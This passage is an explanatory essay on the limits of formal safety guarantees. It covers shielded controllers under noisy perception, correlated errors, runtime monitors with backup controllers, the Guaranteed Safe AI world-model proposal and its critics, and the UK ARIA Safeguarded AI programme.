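The shield starts from a list of safe actions for each state, computed as if the state were visible. Each listed action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ. The shield permits an action if, under every belief within the bounds, the action is on the true state's list with probability at least β. If the system starts in the safe set, then

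P_data[ P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ.

For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 0.36, because the proof treats every wrongly permitted action as fatal.

### How often the shielded systems failed

Scarbro and Mangal simulated four finite models, with 200 runs per setting. A run can fail, finish safely or get stuck because the shield blocks every action. The table shows results for the taxiing task and a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only three observations. For each shield, it lists the results at the value of β with the fewest failures.

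| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| One belief from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |

The intervals led to fewer failures than point estimates, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed within 20 steps. That figure is probably too low, because it is the best result from nine thresholds on the same runs. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, 34% of the runs failed. On the two larger models, with 82 and 344 states, the linear programs were too slow to use.

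The simulations drew the observation probabilities from inside the intervals, so they can't test whether the intervals are right for a real camera. It is also unclear whether the intervals' error level of 0.05 applies to each one separately. If it does, the union bound gives no overall confidence, because the taxiing model has 256 intervals.

Intervals learned separately for each state still apply when a new controller visits the states in different proportions, because this doesn't change how often the network misreads a given state. Fog, however, does change that rate. Scarbro and Mangal describe the intervals as a guard against such changes too, but the intervals only cover sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. If the network misreads 5% of 10,000 clear-weather images, the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%, far below an error rate of 30% in fog.

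### Errors with a common cause

The belief update assumes that, given the state, the network's errors at successive steps are independent. Suppose an aircraft is either left or right of the centre line, and the network's answer is wrong in 10% of the labelled images. The cause is a shadow that is present 10% of the time, lasts for minutes and reverses every answer. An engineer who doesn't know about the shadow correctly concludes from images taken at random times that the network is right with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92.

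Now the network reports "left" five times in a row. Starting from even odds, the lowest probability of "left" that the intervals allow is

0.88⁵ / (0.88⁵ + 0.12⁵) ≈ 0.99995.

The shadow reverses either all five answers or none, so five answers carry no more information than one, and the true probability is 0.9. A shield with β = 0.95 would wrongly permit an action that is safe only on the left. More images would narrow the intervals without correcting the mistake.

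Hidden variables can cause the same error even when the controller sees the position perfectly. Suppose a robot has two chances to brake before a staircase. The floor is wet 1% of the time, and braking never works when it is wet. An engineer who tests the two braking points separately, at random times, measures a failure rate of 1% at each. The model multiplies the two rates and gives a probability of falling of 0.0001. The true probability is 0.01, because a floor that is wet at the first attempt is still wet at the second. Both measured rates are correct, but the transfer argument for robust MDPs doesn't apply, because it requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action.

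Testing both attempts in one run would reveal the problem, and the engineer could then add the outcome of the first attempt to the state. More generally, the state is incomplete if the history helps to predict the next state even when the current state is known. Finding that the history doesn't help is weaker evidence that the state is complete, since the engineer may have looked at the wrong part of the history.

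### When the system changes after the data were collected

A certificate also assumes that the system still behaves as it did during data collection. A runtime monitor checks this by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction. If the model comes with an error bound, a single measurement can disprove it. For example, a bound of 0.05 is false if the cart's next position differs from the prediction by more than 0.05, even after allowing for measurement error. But the monitor detects this only after the step, when the cart may already have left its lane.

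The fallback therefore has to be part of the design from the start. Suppose a backup controller always steers the cart towards the centre with the full input of 0.2. It keeps the cart in its lane for errors of up to 0.4, because 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1. The main controller must then keep the predicted next position within 0.6 of the centre. With normal errors, the cart stays within 0.65. If an error of 0.4 occurs, the cart is still in its lane when the monitor detects the error and the backup controller takes over. The cart can no longer use about a third of the lane in normal operation, and the guarantee now depends on the error limit of 0.4 instead of 0.05.

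A change in a probability takes longer to detect. In the earlier example of a worn part, the failure probability rose from 0.001 to 0.02 per trial. A monitor can keep a score of the evidence against the old value, multiplying it by 20 after each failure and by 0.98/0.999 after each success. It resets the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1 and raises an alarm when it reaches 1,000, so on average at least 1,000 trials pass before a false alarm. Once the part is worn, the alarm takes about 170 trials, which typically include three or four failures. If each failure is a crash, this is too late, and the monitor has to track an earlier sign, such as a longer braking distance. No monitor can detect a change in states the system hasn't visited since the change.

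### A world model for AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

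The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and formally verified "sound abstractions" of physical laws rank higher still. If the real environment can move from one state to another in one step, then in a sound abstraction every abstract state that matches the second must be reachable in one step from some abstract state that matches the first. If every real state matches exactly one abstract state, this is the step condition of a simulation relation.

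Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to represent it by a set of possible behaviours and to require a proof that holds for every behaviour in the set. A robust MDP treats uncertain transition probabilities in the same way. They suggest modelling people this way because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself amount to a general AI.

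The difficulty is choosing the uncertainty set. Suppose a pedestrian beside the road could step into a car's path within half a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 7 metres in that time but needs about 12 to stop, so from some positions it can neither pass in time nor stop before reaching the pedestrian. Even with instant reactions, the car could not be certified above about 29 km/h. Certifying a higher speed requires assuming that pedestrians won't step out, which is sometimes false.

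Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors that remain in the model. If the probability of an error is at most ε per step, a policy proven safe over n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, as with the δ of a probabilistic simulation relation. A 99% guarantee over a million steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred million. By the rule for failure-free runs, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 million error-free observations, all drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate.

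### Models of people, cells and the internet

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes objections from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that the proofs would be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software but not the landing.

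The objection is strongest for systems that nobody can describe from first principles. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't provide, so engineers would have to infer them from data. Yet one of their proposed applications is an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. People also respond to the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. The change would also invalidate a world model learned from data collected before it. On the internet, an AI system deals with software that other people, some of them hostile, can change at any time. An uncertainty set large enough to be sure of containing the environment's true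 behaviour may then include harm under every useful policy.

Defenders reply that the model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting its exact value. They see current or near-future uses in restricted domains such as passenger aviation and railways, and argue that engineers often need to model only one level of detail. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, for example, learned in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and it later beat some human players.

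Soundness is easier to achieve than exactness, but someone still has to establish the limit of 50 degrees. Data alone can't establish it, as Huang and colleagues proved for model errors. The table-tennis robot is weak evidence, since a player can win despite many wrong predictions, and the springs admittedly have no certified error bound.

Dickson also objects that guarantees may hold only for short periods. According to the defence, short periods can be enough if the verifier checks, over the next two or more steps, that a backup controller could still recover the system. The cart's fallback can do this because the lane has a safe centre to return to, but no backup controller can undo the publication of a pathogen's design.

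Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs accuracy only along the path it chooses, and it can choose a path it predicts well, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is sound wherever the system might go. Their more persuasive argument is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit enough for others to challenge.

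### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the proposal in a £59 million programme launched by Dalrymple, who is now its technical adviser. Nine teams received funding in 2025 to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

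ARIA has since moved away from physical applications. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or supports physical processes. According to the current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first-phase projects will run to completion, and £22 million will fund eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the end of 2027 as the closing date and writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verification has become less likely.

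The cybersecurity projects largely avoid the problem of validating a learned model. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the specification of its hardware, so engineers don't have to estimate it from data. They still have to assume a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. Attacks on a verified system can reveal gaps in that description, and ARIA's call for proposals included a track for adversarial evaluation. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. This result supports the threat model for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

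The first-phase projects bear more directly on world models. One, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Interviews can uncover variables that a model leaves out. A stronger test would compare the models' predicted ranges with later deliveries, especially after a disruption, but ARIA's description of the project doesn't mention such a comparison.

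Ammann's thesis lists physical control as one of its longer-term targets, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified as one system. A demonstration would test the model against the real environment, but ARIA hasn't decided whether to open another applications call in 2027. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency checks would make the models easier to audit but wouldn't support a safety certificate, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.
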